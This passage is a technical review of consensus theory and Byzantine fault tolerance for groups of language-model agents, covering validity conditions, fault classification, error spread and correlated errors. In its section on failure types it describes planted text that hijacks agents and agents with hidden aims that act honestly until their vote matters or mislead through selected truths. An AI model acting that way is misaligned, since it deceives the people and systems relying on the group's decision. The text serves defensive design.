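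The derivation fits the published results. In *Distributed Consensus Revisited*, Neiger (1993) showed that the number of processors that must stay correct depends on how many values they choose among. In *Efficient and Player-Optimal Strong Consensus*, Fitzi and Garay (2002) gave efficient protocols and tight limits for the same problem in several kinds of network. In York University's *Exercise #6* (2008), students must prove that 13 processes with up to three faults cannot guarantee an honest input when there are five possible values. By the formula, they would need at least 16. Thirteen processes can split 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 over the five values, so any value they choose might come only from faulty processes.

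The exercise also sketches a protocol that works in large enough groups. The processes take turns leading, and a process whose own count is inconclusive adopts the leader's value only if more than f processes have sent it that value.

### Nine agents and 51 numbers

Anand and Pappas asked LLM agents to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50, and Berdoz and colleagues accept a decision only if an honest agent started with it. Under both rules, with one faulty agent, an algorithm needs at least 52 agents to guarantee that the agreed value is an honest input, because the honest-input limit for 51 possible values is n > 51. Nine agents would therefore be too few, even though the ordinary limit requires only four agents to tolerate one fault.

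The faulty agent can pick a number that no honest agent holds, report it to everyone as its starting value and then behave honestly. The group now has nine different numbers, such as 3, 8, 14, 19, 22, 30, 37, 41 and 48, and whichever one the algorithm selects might have come from the faulty agent. A channel that prevents equivocation does not help, because this agent tells everyone the same thing.

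That conclusion follows from the limit, not from an experiment, and it concerns what can be guaranteed. A number that two agents happen to share is safe. But if the eight honest agents drew their numbers at random, all eight would differ in about 56% of games, so the dangerous case would be the more common one.

The group could also gamble. If the agents had a shared source of randomness that the faulty agent could not influence, they could pick one of the nine numbers at random and get an honest one with probability 8/9. For asynchronous networks, Goren and colleagues worked out the best odds that any protocol can guarantee. Suppose a protocol for n = 3f + 1 agents is built to tolerate f faults, and k agents are actually faulty. Unless a large enough majority starts with the same value, the guaranteed probability of a genuine input is at most

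1 − k/(n − f).

The denominator is n − f because the scheduler can delay f honest agents until after the decision. With ten agents and f = 3, one faulty agent lowers the guarantee to 86%, and three lower it to 57%.

*Self-stabilizing Byzantine- and Intrusion-tolerant Consensus* (2021) describes a condition called intrusion tolerance, under which agents never decide a value that only faulty agents proposed and return an error symbol when they cannot decide. Designers combine it with unanimity, since otherwise agents could satisfy it by returning the error every time. Nine agents can meet both conditions with up to four faulty members if they have signatures. Goren and colleagues object that a condition allowing such a default is useless for systems that must keep making progress, like blockchains, because they would do so only when all honest agents happened to start with the same value.

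Without a validity condition, the non-faulty agents could win this game by always answering 25, however many other agents were faulty, just as agents could solve the AgentsNet task by always answering 0.

### Between the lowest and the highest

Range validity is much easier to guarantee in the same game. The agents sort the shared list and take the median, which discards the four lowest and four highest of the nine values. The result therefore stays within the honest range with up to four faulty agents. *AutoPilot* (2026), a system that steers a fault-tolerant protocol using reports from the machines that run it, uses the median for this reason.

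| Condition for nine agents choosing among 51 numbers | Faulty agents tolerated with signatures | Without signatures |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any number | Any number |
| Weak | Any number | 2 |
| Unanimity | 4 | 2 |
| Range | 4 | 2 |
| Unanimity, plus an honest input or an error | 4 | 2 |
| Honest input | 0 | 0 |

(The table assumes synchronous rounds and direct links between all the agents.)

A range only makes sense if the values have a meaningful order. Constantinescu and colleagues point out that it would mean nothing in an election with numbered candidates. If option 1 is to deploy, option 2 to delete the old servers and option 3 to hold, a team divided between 1 and 3 should not compromise on 2. For agents that rank options, *Byzantine Game Theory* (2025) mentions a condition called Pareto validity: if every honest agent ranks one option above another, the group must too. For a plain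 vote, *Efficient Player-Optimal Protocols For Strong And Differential Consensus* (2003) limits how many fewer honest votes the winner may have than any other value. Picking the most common entry on a shared list keeps that gap to at most f, since faulty agents can supply at most f of the winner's votes.

Decisions that combine several quantities are harder. Suppose three honest agents propose 2 servers for 20 minutes, 4 for 40 and 6 for 60, while two faulty agents both propose 0 servers for 100 minutes. The median number of servers is 2 and the median time is 60 minutes. Each figure lies within the honest range, but together they break the pattern of ten minutes per server that all the honest proposals shared. To rule this out, the decision must lie inside the smallest convex shape that contains the honest proposals, which here is a line segment. For d quantities, *Practical Validity Conditions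 for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2026) cites a proof that this requires n > (d + 1) × f. With two faults and two quantities, the example would need at least seven agents instead of five.

### Which condition a test uses

Experiments with LLM agents differ considerably in what they require of the agreed value. AgentsNet and De Marzo and colleagues' simulations count any shared answer as a success. Berdoz and colleagues require the value to be an honest agent's input, and Gao compares the group's answer with the correct one.

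This makes it hard to compare success rates across these tests. If a test has no validity condition, honest agents could pass it by always giving the same fixed answer, even when other agents are faulty. Under the honest-input rule, a group may fail at a task that no algorithm could guarantee to solve. It also matters whether the honest agents disagreed or all settled on the faulty agent's number, because in many networks a better protocol could prevent only the disagreement.

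### When one answer is right

None of the conditions based on starting values requires the agreed value to be correct. Suppose five honest agents estimate how long a database change will take. The right answer is 20 minutes, but they all overlook the same slow step and start with 12. Unanimity validity and weak validity both require them to decide 12. If one agent notices the slow step during the discussion and persuades the rest to decide 20, the group gets the right answer but violates both conditions.

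The rule is this strict because the other four agents cannot be sure that the agent with the persuasive argument is honest. If one agent can persuade four others to give up a shared position, a dishonest agent may be able to do so too.

A designer can reduce the conflict by having the agents discuss the problem first, then using their resulting opinions as the starting values for a consensus protocol. If the discussion has moved everyone to 20, validity then requires them to agree on 20. But the protocol protects only the final vote, so a faulty agent can still mislead the others during the discussion.

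Range validity would similarly have ruled out the correct answer for some roles in Gao's pooling task, where the right number of workers lay outside the range of the first estimates. Sharing the facts through a protocol such as OM would avoid this, but a faulty agent could still lie about a fact that only it knows, and no other agent could contradict it.

An outside check avoids both conflicts. The release team can run the tests on a proposed fix, and a program can verify a mathematical proof line by line. Under external validity, the agents may abandon a wrong answer they all started with, or choose one outside their initial range, as long as the new answer passes the check.

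A check can also reduce the number of honest agents that a group needs. If only one answer can pass, an honest agent that has found it sends it to all the others, who run the check and accept it. The honest agents then agree without voting, however many agents are faulty. If several answers can pass, as when a theorem has many proofs, the agents still have to choose the same one. With signatures and synchronous rounds, each agent can broadcast a candidate so that all honest agents have the same list, and they take the first candidate on it that passes, so one honest agent with a passing candidate is again enough.

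Published protocols often assume more than that. *Optimal Subcubic Byzantine Agreement with Plain PKI* (2026) defines one version in which every honest agent must start with a value that passes, and another in which at least a tenth of the group must be honest agents with such values.

External validity would be trivial if the designer could fix in advance a value that passes the check, since such a value is always acceptable. Civit and colleagues explain why a blockchain's designer cannot do this. The check is whether a client has correctly signed a transaction, and the machines cannot decide on a transaction before they have seen the client's signature. Likewise, no designer can build in a proof that nobody has found yet.

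Goren and colleagues note that, under external validity, the agents can agree on a faulty agent's value even if the honest agents all started with a single different value. This hardly matters if the agreed value is a correct proof, but it matters more if two versions of a program pass all the tests and the faulty agent's version is far slower.

A check also misses any fault it doesn't test for. Every agent that used the outdated tests B ran on the release would have approved the faulty change. All honest agents must also get the same result from the check. If each asks a language model whether an answer is good enough, they may disagree about which answers pass. Some answers, such as an estimate of how long a database change will take, can't be checked until the work is done.

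## Which failures of language-model agents count as Byzantine

Every limit so far depends on f, the number of faulty agents, so anyone who applies them to LLM agents must decide which failures to count. An agent that stops replying for good has crashed, and one that deliberately tells two other agents different things is Byzantine. Researchers disagree about how to classify a *hallucination*, a false statement that a model makes with apparent confidence.

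It helps to ask what the other agents see. Bonomi, Del Pozzo and colleagues (2016), in *Approximate Agreement under Mobile Byzantine Faults*, use a classification from earlier work. A fault is *benign* if every non-faulty agent notices it at once, *symmetric* if they all see the same bad behaviour, and *asymmetric* if different agents may see different behaviour. With b benign, s symmetric and a asymmetric faults, agents that trim and average can reach approximate agreement if

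n > 3a + 2s + b.

An equivocating agent therefore uses up as much of the team's tolerance as three silent agents. The release team of five could tolerate one equivocator and one silent agent, or two agents that each send everyone the same false number. It could not tolerate one equivocator and one agent that sends everyone the same false number.

### Six failures and their classical counterparts

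| Failure | Closest classical fault | Can it equivocate? | Can it collude? | Does it persist? | Does it adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout or malformed output | Crash or omission | Only in effect, if some recipients get the message and others do not | No | Until a retry or restart | No |
| Hallucination | Disputed | By accident | No, but several agents may make the same error | While the false statement stays in the conversation | It has no aim, but the model may find new arguments for it |
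| Misunderstood rules | Byzantine, without malice | By accident | No, but several agents may share the misreading | Often for the whole run | Only if someone corrects it |
| Planted text | Byzantine | Yes | Yes, if several agents read it | While the text stays in the agent's history or memory | Yes, with the model's own abilities |
| Hidden aim | Byzantine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Impostor | Byzantine, and may also break the assumption that senders are known | Yes | Yes | Until someone removes it | Yes |

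In synchronous rounds, a timeout is benign because every agent can see that a message is missing. Software can treat a malformed message as missing by rejecting it. If the software passes the message on, one recipient may guess what it meant while another ignores it, which makes the fault asymmetric.

Incomplete messages are harder to notice. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran LLM teams more than 29,000 times and deliberately dropped, delayed or damaged some of their messages. Among 8,335 failed runs with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble. That share was 76.2% when messages arrived with part of their content missing, because the remaining text still read like a normal message and the next agent carried on.

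A hallucination breaks the protocol if it makes an agent send a message that does not follow from its algorithm and inputs. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, in *The Fault Detection Problem*, call a machine correct if its outputs follow from its assigned algorithm and its inputs, including local inputs that no other machine can observe. An LLM agent's opinion of a code change can count as a local input. If B wrongly believes that the tests passed and votes to deploy, B is still correct, because its vote follows from that input. But if B reports that E voted "deploy" when E voted "hold", B has sent a message that a correct agent would not send. This is a commission fault in Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's terms, even if B misremembered the vote and did not lie.

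Hallucinations can also cause unintended equivocation. An agent that writes to each neighbour separately may tell one that the tests passed and another that they failed.

An agent that takes the minimum when the rule says majority is Byzantine by the classical definition, even though the deviation is not malicious. This classification requires an explicit rule. If the instructions say only "try to agree", two agents can choose incompatible methods and both comply. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis et al., 2004) would call that a specification fault, because the flaw is in the description of what the system should do.

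Planted text is text that someone places in a document, web page or message so that an agent will follow it instead of its own instructions. The agent may then carry out any instruction in the text. Several agents that read the same text can act together without contacting each other.

An agent with a hidden aim can also behave well until its vote matters, and it may not need to lie. *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of LLM agent groups, describes research in which individually truthful reports led a group to a false belief. An agent that selects truthful reports to mislead the group, and otherwise obeys the protocol, looks just like an honest agent with unusual opinions.

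The theorems assume that no one can impersonate an agent. If an outsider can send messages in E's name, an honest E will appear to equivocate. Signatures prevent this, but they do not stop one operator from registering many agents. If the release team admits anyone and one operator adds three faulty agents, bringing the team to eight, the team has more faulty members than the two it can tolerate. Yang and colleagues conclude that a claim about what fraction of malicious agents a system can tolerate is incomplete unless the system also defines who counts as a participant.

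### Two uses of "Byzantine"

The meaning of "Byzantine" has broadened over time. Lamport and colleagues introduced the Byzantine generals problem by describing components that "give conflicting information to different parts of the system". Avizienis and colleagues reserve the term for failures that different users perceive differently. In the classical theorems, it covers any departure from the protocol. Some work on LLM agents now extends it to agents that follow the protocol but get the answer wrong.

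Lee and colleagues call an agent Byzantine if it departs from ideal behaviour and sends unreliable information in some round. They distinguish "adversarial Byzantine" agents, which break the protocol, from "faulty Byzantine" agents, which follow it but give wrong or noisy answers, perhaps because their models are too weak for the task. *Beyond Federated Learning* (2026) similarly calls hallucinations that spread through a network of medical agents a new form of the Byzantine problem.

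Jo and Park take the opposite view in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025). They count agents as honest even if they hallucinate, while Byzantine agents may equivocate, collude, fail to respond or score other agents' answers unfairly. The boundary is not entirely clear, because Jo and Park also assume that honest answers are no more unusual than a known probability distribution predicts. Berdoz and colleagues use "Byzantine" for agents that try to disrupt or bias the consensus.

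The disagreement comes largely from different goals. Lee and colleagues want agents to find correct answers. An agent that receives a wrong answer usually cannot tell whether its sender lied or made a mistake, and the motive hardly matters when filtering out bad answers. The consensus theorems are about protecting a group against agents that equivocate or misreport what others said, and an honest agent with a wrong opinion does neither.

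### An agent that is wrong once in twenty

Suppose each of the five release agents is wrong on one question in twenty, at random and independently of the others, and otherwise follows the protocol. Is such an agent always faulty, sometimes faulty or never faulty?

Read literally, Lee and colleagues' phrase "in some round" makes an agent Byzantine after a single error. An agent that is right 95% of the time has only a 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of answering 100 questions without an error, so over a long run nearly every agent is Byzantine. Then f is 5 out of 5, and no theorem gives a guarantee. Biely and Hutle (2011) similarly objected that the classical model "stigmatized" a process as Byzantine forever once it sent a wrong value, which does not suit systems that run for years and need to take repaired machines back. Lee and colleagues soften their definition by describing faulty agents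 as *temporary* Byzantine agents, since further discussion may correct them.

One could instead count the faulty agents separately for each question. *Tolerating corrupted communication* (Biely, Widder and colleagues, 2007) offers a precedent, because it models transient faults as corrupted messages that may come from any process. A team of five agents can tolerate one fault, but two or more agents are wrong on 2.3% of questions. A team of seven can tolerate two faults, and three or more agents are wrong on 0.4%.

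On Jo and Park's definition, the agent is never faulty and adds nothing to f. If all five follow a suitable protocol, they always agree, and their accuracy is a separate matter. On a yes-or-no question decided by majority, the team is wrong only if at least three agents err, which happens on about 0.1% of questions. Even if one member is Byzantine and always opposes the right answer, two of the other four must also err, which happens on 1.4%. So counting every mistake as a Byzantine fault exaggerates the danger here about twentyfold, because it prepares for equivocation that mistaken agents do not commit. (All these figures depend on independent errors, which copies of one model may not make.)

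Lee and colleagues' experiments show how hard their definition is to apply. Four of their seven agents run on a stronger model, two run on a weaker one that they label faulty Byzantine, and one is an adversary. The filter allows for three Byzantine agents. But on the mathematics problems, the four "reliable" agents were wrong about a fifth of the time before any discussion. If those errors were independent, at least one of the four would start out wrong on 59% of the problems. A fully linked group would then contain more Byzantine agents, by the stated definition, than the filter allows. In practice, Lee and colleagues seem to use the label for a model known to be weak.

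In *MeshHeal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) count only a sustained drop below an agent's usual performance as a failure, since even a healthy LLM agent sometimes gives a wrong answer. An agent that normally misses one question in twenty is healthy, but it would be failing if it began to miss one in three. This is a sensible way to decide which agents to stop using. However, detecting such a drop takes many questions, so this criterion cannot determine f for the current question.

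A designer probably needs two numbers, f for the agents that might break the protocol and an error rate for those that follow it.

### When a message can make an agent faulty

In 1980 Pease and colleagues assumed that "nonfaulty processors always communicate honestly". The classical proofs allow at most f agents to be faulty during a run, and they assume that messages from faulty agents can't make other agents faulty.

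Ordinary software meets this condition. In the oral-messages algorithm, a false "retreat" may change the majority that a lieutenant computes, but it does not change the program that computes it. The exception is a security hole that lets a message take over the program. As Avizienis and colleagues explain, an outside attack usually succeeds only if the system already contains such a vulnerability, which programmers can repair once they find it.

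LLM agents are vulnerable to manipulation by design. An agent's instructions and the messages from other agents both reach the model as text, and the agent is useful in a discussion only if that text can change its mind. A message can persuade an honest agent of something wrong, but the agent remains honest as long as it follows the rules. A message can also instruct the agent to break the rules, and if the agent obeys, it increases f, the number of Byzantine agents.

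The number of faulty agents could rise quickly. Suppose seven agents use a three-round protocol that tolerates two Byzantine members, and only one agent is faulty at first. If every faulty agent won over another agent each round, there would be two faulty agents in the second round and four in the third, exceeding the limit before the protocol finished.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about growing numbers, but it goes too far in concluding that the classical guarantees do not apply to LLM agents at all. The guarantees still hold if f covers every agent that becomes faulty before the end of the run, although nobody can name a safe f if influence spreads freely. The survey also argues that classical protocols assume deterministic behaviour, whereas LLM output is random. But randomness alone does not make an agent faulty,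 since the honest agents in Ben-Or's protocol flip coins.

### Measured spread

The clearest evidence of one agent's influence comes from *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026). Its 120 stories follow an object, such as a turnip, as characters move it. Each of five agents knows only part of the story, but together they know enough to work out where the object ends up. Two of the agents saw the last move, and in the deceptive version one of these witnesses gives a false account. All five agents give statements and then discuss the case for three rounds. Yan and colleagues count a success if at least three of the four agents other than that witness vote for the right place.

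Groups running on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5 succeeded in 72.5% of runs when every witness was honest and in 14.2% when one lied. About half of the failed runs with a liar ended with a majority for the false location, and the rest ended with no majority. Of the three models, Grok-4.5 had the highest success rate without a liar and the lowest with one.

The true account reached the discussion every time because the other witness gave it. The remaining three agents mentioned both accounts about equally often, but the share of their statements that endorsed the liar's account rose to 70.7% during the discussion, compared with about 25% for the honest witness's account.

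Yan and colleagues then tested, with GPT-5.5 only, whether the liar had to stay.

| What the key witness did | Runs in which the others found the right place |
|---|---|
| Left without giving any evidence | 93 of 120 |
| Gave one false statement and left | 37 of 120 |
| Gave a false statement and stayed to defend it | 31 of 120 |

The first row shows that the other four agents had enough evidence without this witness. A single false statement caused most of the harm. In the last round, after the liar had gone, 197 of the 480 honest agents across the 120 runs still supported the false location, an average of 1.6 per group. All 197 had become faulty by Lee and colleagues' definition, but none had by Jo and Park's, because they reported what they believed and broke no rule. The experiment therefore shows that errors can spread between agents, but not that messages made agents break the protocol.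 The models also ran with little or no reasoning, so groups that reason for longer might resist false statements better.

Adding three observers with no evidence of their own to the discussion led to 90% fewer majorities for the false location. It also led to fewer majorities for the true location, so the larger group was safer but reached fewer decisions.

Misinformed agents are not always especially persuasive. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studied debates among three agents, none of which intended to deceive but some of which had read a false passage. The study used three open models and selected passages that other models had judged misleading. An uninformed agent was no more likely to adopt a misinformed agent's answer than that of any other agent it disagreed with. A misinformed agent still won over more agents, 0.17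 to 0.53 per debate compared with 0.03 to 0.15 for an uninformed one, because it disagreed with the others more often.

When one agent in three was misinformed, debate was never significantly better than a simple majority vote among three agents that had read the same material but did not talk. It was worse on questions of moral judgement, by 7 to 12 percentage points when the debate ended in a vote. When most of the agents were misinformed, debate often helped, by up to 24 points. These results probably differ from those for the turnip stories because of what the agents could check. Becker and colleagues' questions concern common sense, general knowledge and morals, so an uninformed agent could often find the answer alone, while an agent that did not see the turnip move has to rely on a witness.

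An agent's position in the network also matters. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) reports that hallucinations from central agents spread faster and reached more of the network, while those from agents at the edge often stayed there.

### Faults that move from agent to agent

Computer scientists studied spreading faults long before LLMs existed. In *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, Ostrovsky and Yung (1991) considered an adversary that moves through a network like a virus. Every machine may be infected at some point, but only a limited fraction can be infected in any one round. They assumed that the system can detect infected machines as fast as the adversary infects new ones.

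In the models that Bonomi and colleagues compare, up to f agents are faulty at a time, and when a fault moves to another agent, the one it leaves has to recover. If faults can move between rounds, up to f other agents may be recovering while f are faulty. The faulty agents are asymmetric and add 3f to the number of agents the network needs. The number added by the recovering agents depends on what they send.

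| What a recovering agent does | Kind of fault | Requirement | Smallest team for one moving fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows it was faulty and stays silent for a round | Benign | n > 4f | 5 |
| Does not know, and sends everyone the same possibly wrong value | Symmetric | n > 5f | 6 |
| Does not know, and sends messages that the fault prepared | Asymmetric | n > 6f | 7 |

In another model, faults spread only with the protocol's messages, as a virus might, and recovering agents can detect that they are recovering. This model requires only n > 3f, the same as for faults that never move.

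That model seems closest to an LLM agent network, but its lenient limit depends on a fault leaving one agent when it reaches another, so that the total never exceeds f. A persuasive message stays in its sender's history even after the sender passes a copy to another agent. Bonomi and colleagues also assume that each process keeps a correct copy of its program in memory that no fault can alter, and reloads it once the fault has gone. A developer can reload an LLM agent's original instructions just as easily, but if the conversation history stays, the agent will read the same message again in the next round.

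Clearing the history would bring the network closer to the mobile models, but it would also erase everything useful that other agents had said. Yang and colleagues note that researchers have studied recovery much less than spread, especially where the influence persists in memories, files or newly created agents after its source is gone.

### Restoring the premise in part

The strictest way for developers to limit what a message can do is to use *typed* messages, which software accepts only if they have a fixed form, such as the single word "deploy" or "hold". This prevents agents from sending arguments or instructions, but also explanations. In Gao's experiment, the pooling task became nearly impossible when agents could send only numbers.

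A looser approach keeps the free text but separates it from the agent's instructions and marks it as material to assess, not orders to follow. The model still reads the text, so this lowers the risk without removing it. Becker and colleagues similarly warned agents in one sentence that the extra information might be unreliable. Under voting, the warning recovered up to 18 percentage points of accuracy, and it did not significantly reduce accuracy when the information was true.

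The most dependable measure is to have ordinary code run the protocol instead of the model. In Chen and colleagues' system, each agent consists of an LLM and a separate controller that follows fixed rules. When an agent's answers get worse, its neighbours stop giving it tasks, but its controller keeps relaying messages. If similar code collected, forwarded and counted the release team's votes, no text could make an agent equivocate or misreport a colleague's vote, short of an attack on the software itself.

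The model would still choose the vote, and another agent's argument could change it. Fixed code can therefore keep f, the number of Byzantine agents, from growing while the honest agents adopt the same wrong answer one after another.

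## Errors that many agents share

Honest agents can pick up mistakes from each other, but they can also make the same mistake before they exchange any messages. If the five release agents run on the same model or read the same outdated test results, they may all vote to deploy a broken change. *Correlated errors* are errors that several agents make on the same cases because they share something, such as a model or a source of information.

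The classical theorems of Byzantine fault tolerance cover any f faulty agents, including f agents that collude, so f agents that fail together are no harder to tolerate than f agents that fail separately. Some writers nevertheless treat correlated errors as a gap in the theory. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) wrongly states that Byzantine fault tolerance "assumes independent node failures". Their later paper, *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026), says that Byzantine agents may collude and that the model does not assume independence. *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) explains that shared failures matter when they exceed the number a protocol allows for, or when they break an assumption about errors on which a guarantee rests.

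*Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (2026) points out that protocols guarantee complete safety up to a threshold of f failures and nothing beyond it, so in practice their guarantees are only probabilistic. Anyone who estimates the probability of more than f failures by multiplying the agents' individual failure rates assumes that the agents fail independently.

### Seven agents, each wrong 5% of the time

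Take again the team of seven that tolerates two faults. If a cautious designer counts every wrong answer as a fault, and each agent errs independently in 5% of cases, the probability that three or more are wrong is

1 − 0.95⁷ − 7(0.05)(0.95⁶) − 21(0.05²)(0.95⁵) ≈ 0.004,

or about 0.4%.

Now suppose that a shared cause makes all seven agents err in 4% of cases, and that each also errs independently in about 1% of the remaining cases, which keeps its overall error rate at 5%. Three or more agents are now wrong about 4% of the time, ten times as often as before. An operator who tested the agents one at a time could not distinguish the two situations, because each agent's error rate is 5% in both.

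Adding agents helps only if the errors are independent:

| Agents (n) | Faults tolerated (f) | More than f wrong, independent errors | More than f wrong, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| 7 | 2 | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.1% | 4.0% |
| 13 | 4 | 0.03% | 4.0% |

The shared cause raises the failure rate by an even larger factor if the designer doesn't treat wrong answers as Byzantine faults and uses a simple majority vote. With independent errors, four or more of the seven agents are wrong in about 0.02% of cases. With the shared cause, the figure is again 4%, about two hundred times higher.

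### Why extra votes stop helping

Let p be each agent's error rate and ρ the correlation between any two agents' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The share of wrong votes in a group of n then has variance

p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

The term (1 − ρ)/n shrinks as the group grows, but ρ does not. Even an unlimited number of agents cannot bring the variance below p(1 − p)ρ. Put another way, n correlated votes vary as much as

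n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the models judged how one sentence related to the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation would not raise this number above about 2.6.

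All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions; if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such question would be expected. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single model, and it was less accurate than the best model on two other datasets. Unanimous answers were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli took the majority label of 100 people as correct, and a third of the questions came from the group on which people disagreed most.

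The pairwise correlation between agents' errors also doesn't determine how often more than f agents are wrong together, which a protocol designer needs to know. Suppose again that seven agents are each wrong 5% of the time. If a random pair errs in 17.5% of cases and no agent errs otherwise, a protocol with f = 2 always stays within its limit. But a rare shared cause that makes all seven err in 0.64% of cases, combined with independent errors the rest of the time, can produce the same individual error rates and the same correlation of 0.12. Three or more agents are then wrong in about 0.9% of cases, so the protocol exceeds its limit that often.

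### What models do when they vote

The largest of the voting studies is Li and Hai (2026), *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. In it, 28 models cast 174,384 votes to approve or reject items on four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking solutions to maths problems, reviewing code and telling true answers from common misconceptions. Every item had a known answer. The experimenters had planted errors in about half of the maths solutions and 44% of the programs.

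Li and Hai treat each vote as the result of a hidden score. Part of this score is shared by all the models, and the rest is specific to each one. They estimate the correlation between these scores, which is generally higher than the correlation between the errors. The score correlation averaged about 0.6 among open models from different families. When one model answered the same question several times with some randomness, the median correlation was 1.00. The repeated answers were nearly identical, so taking the majority of three brought almost no improvement.

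In the simplest version of this model, all agents have the same accuracy a, which is above one half, and the same score correlation r. As the group grows, the error rate of its majority vote approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a)/√r),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For agents that are right 80% of the time with a correlation of 0.6, the limit is about 14%. An infinite committee would therefore remove less than a third of a single agent's 20% error rate.

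Under the same model, the 4% in the seven-agent example seems plausible. If each agent errs in 5% of cases and the correlation is 0.6, more than a third of a very large group errs together in about 3.8% of cases. This is only an illustration, because Li and Hai did not measure the 0.6 correlation on agents with a 5% error rate, and the assumption that scores are normally distributed may not hold for rare events.

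Li and Hai also tested whether knowing the correlations helps to decide how many approvals to require. They fitted their model on half of the items and measured the loss from wrong decisions on the other half, weighting false approvals against false rejections in several ratios. On their scale, majority voting had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing the approval threshold according to these weights, while still assuming independent errors, reduced the loss to 52.50. Taking the correlations into account reduced it further, to 50.77, so most of the gain came from weighing the two kinds of mistake.

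*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote scored 0.843, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

In the study by Manrique and colleagues, the majority vote was more accurate than eleven of the fifteen models and about ten points above the fifteen-model average of 0.75. It was less accurate than the best four, whose votes counted no more than those of weaker models. Fifteen independent models that were each right 75% of the time would form a correct majority on about 98% of questions, so correlated errors must have greatly reduced the majority's accuracy. Manrique and colleagues are therefore only partly right to conclude that majority voting does not help because the models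 fail together.

For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the fifteen models chose the right option. Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the group "knows" the answer. That seems generous, since with four options one of the models will often be right by luck. Flaws in the test also caused a few of the shared failures. Some questions depended on a document the models did not have, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

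Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, compared the vote of every possible trio of models in three test pools with the trio's best member.

| Test | Trios | Trios whose vote beat their best member |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 4,060 | 10% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 1,540 | 5% |
| MuSiQue (questions that combine several documents) | 1,140 | 0.6% |

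In every trio, another member correctly answered some questions that the best member got wrong, but a vote can use a correct answer only if a second member also has it. Let D be the share of questions that both members of a pair get wrong, averaged over the three pairs, and F the share that all three get wrong. The vote's error rate is 3D − 2F, so its accuracy depends entirely on errors that members share. Kim also cites two 2025 studies that found that stronger models make more similar mistakes, so better models may not remove the problem.

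### Finding shared errors without an answer key

All these studies needed questions with known answers, but in practice an operator usually sees only that two agents agree. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, looked for shared errors that can be detected without an answer key.

Researchers checked for shared errors by pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if two models both accept both claims, they have made the same mistake. This can be detected without knowing which claim is true. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. If they also both accept the true claim in six of those ten, the check finds six shared errors. It misses the other four because at least one model rejected the true claim,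 which makes that model's answers look consistent.

Gorbett and colleagues tried this on open models with between 1.7 and 405 billion parameters. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. On the worst dataset, 37% of what a typical pair of models agreed on was false. The models gave one-word verdicts without reasoning first, so these error rates are probably higher than those of an agent that works through a problem. The check also gives only a minimum for shared errors, because two models that never contradict themselves could share many errors and still pass.

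### The honest quorum problem

Correlated errors can lead agents to a wrong decision even when the protocol works perfectly. In an example from *The Honest Quorum Problem*, an operator asks to give a deployment account write access to a production system. Several agents review the same evidence, and each signs one vote, replies on time and never equivocates. Enough of them approve that the access is granted, although it breaks a rule that keeps deployment and production separate.

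He and Yu call such a mistake an *epistemic fault*: an agent follows the voting protocol but judges the action wrongly. They keep "Byzantine" for agents that break the protocol, and add two numbers to the usual f:

- e is a limit on how many honest agents will approve the same invalid action. The true number may exceed it only with a small probability δ.
- u is a limit on how many honest agents will fail to support a valid action, because they reject it, abstain, time out or send an unusable reply. The true number may exceed it only with a small probability ε.

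An action passes when q agents have signed their approval. The quorum q must meet three conditions:

- q > f + e, so that the Byzantine agents and the mistaken honest ones cannot approve an invalid action by themselves.
- 2q − n > f, so that any two quorums share an honest agent. This is the usual overlap rule.
- q ≤ n − f − u, so that the remaining honest agents can approve a valid action without help.

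Ignoring rounding, some value of q meets all three conditions if n > 2f + e + u and n > 3f + 2u. With no epistemic faults, these two inequalities reduce to the classical n > 3f.

The overlap condition does not depend on e or u, because an honest agent that is wrong still signs only one vote. Counting mistaken agents as Byzantine, which gives the cautious rule n ≥ 3(f + e) + 1, therefore requires more agents than necessary. With f = 1, e = 2 and u = 1, that rule requires ten agents, but seven are enough.

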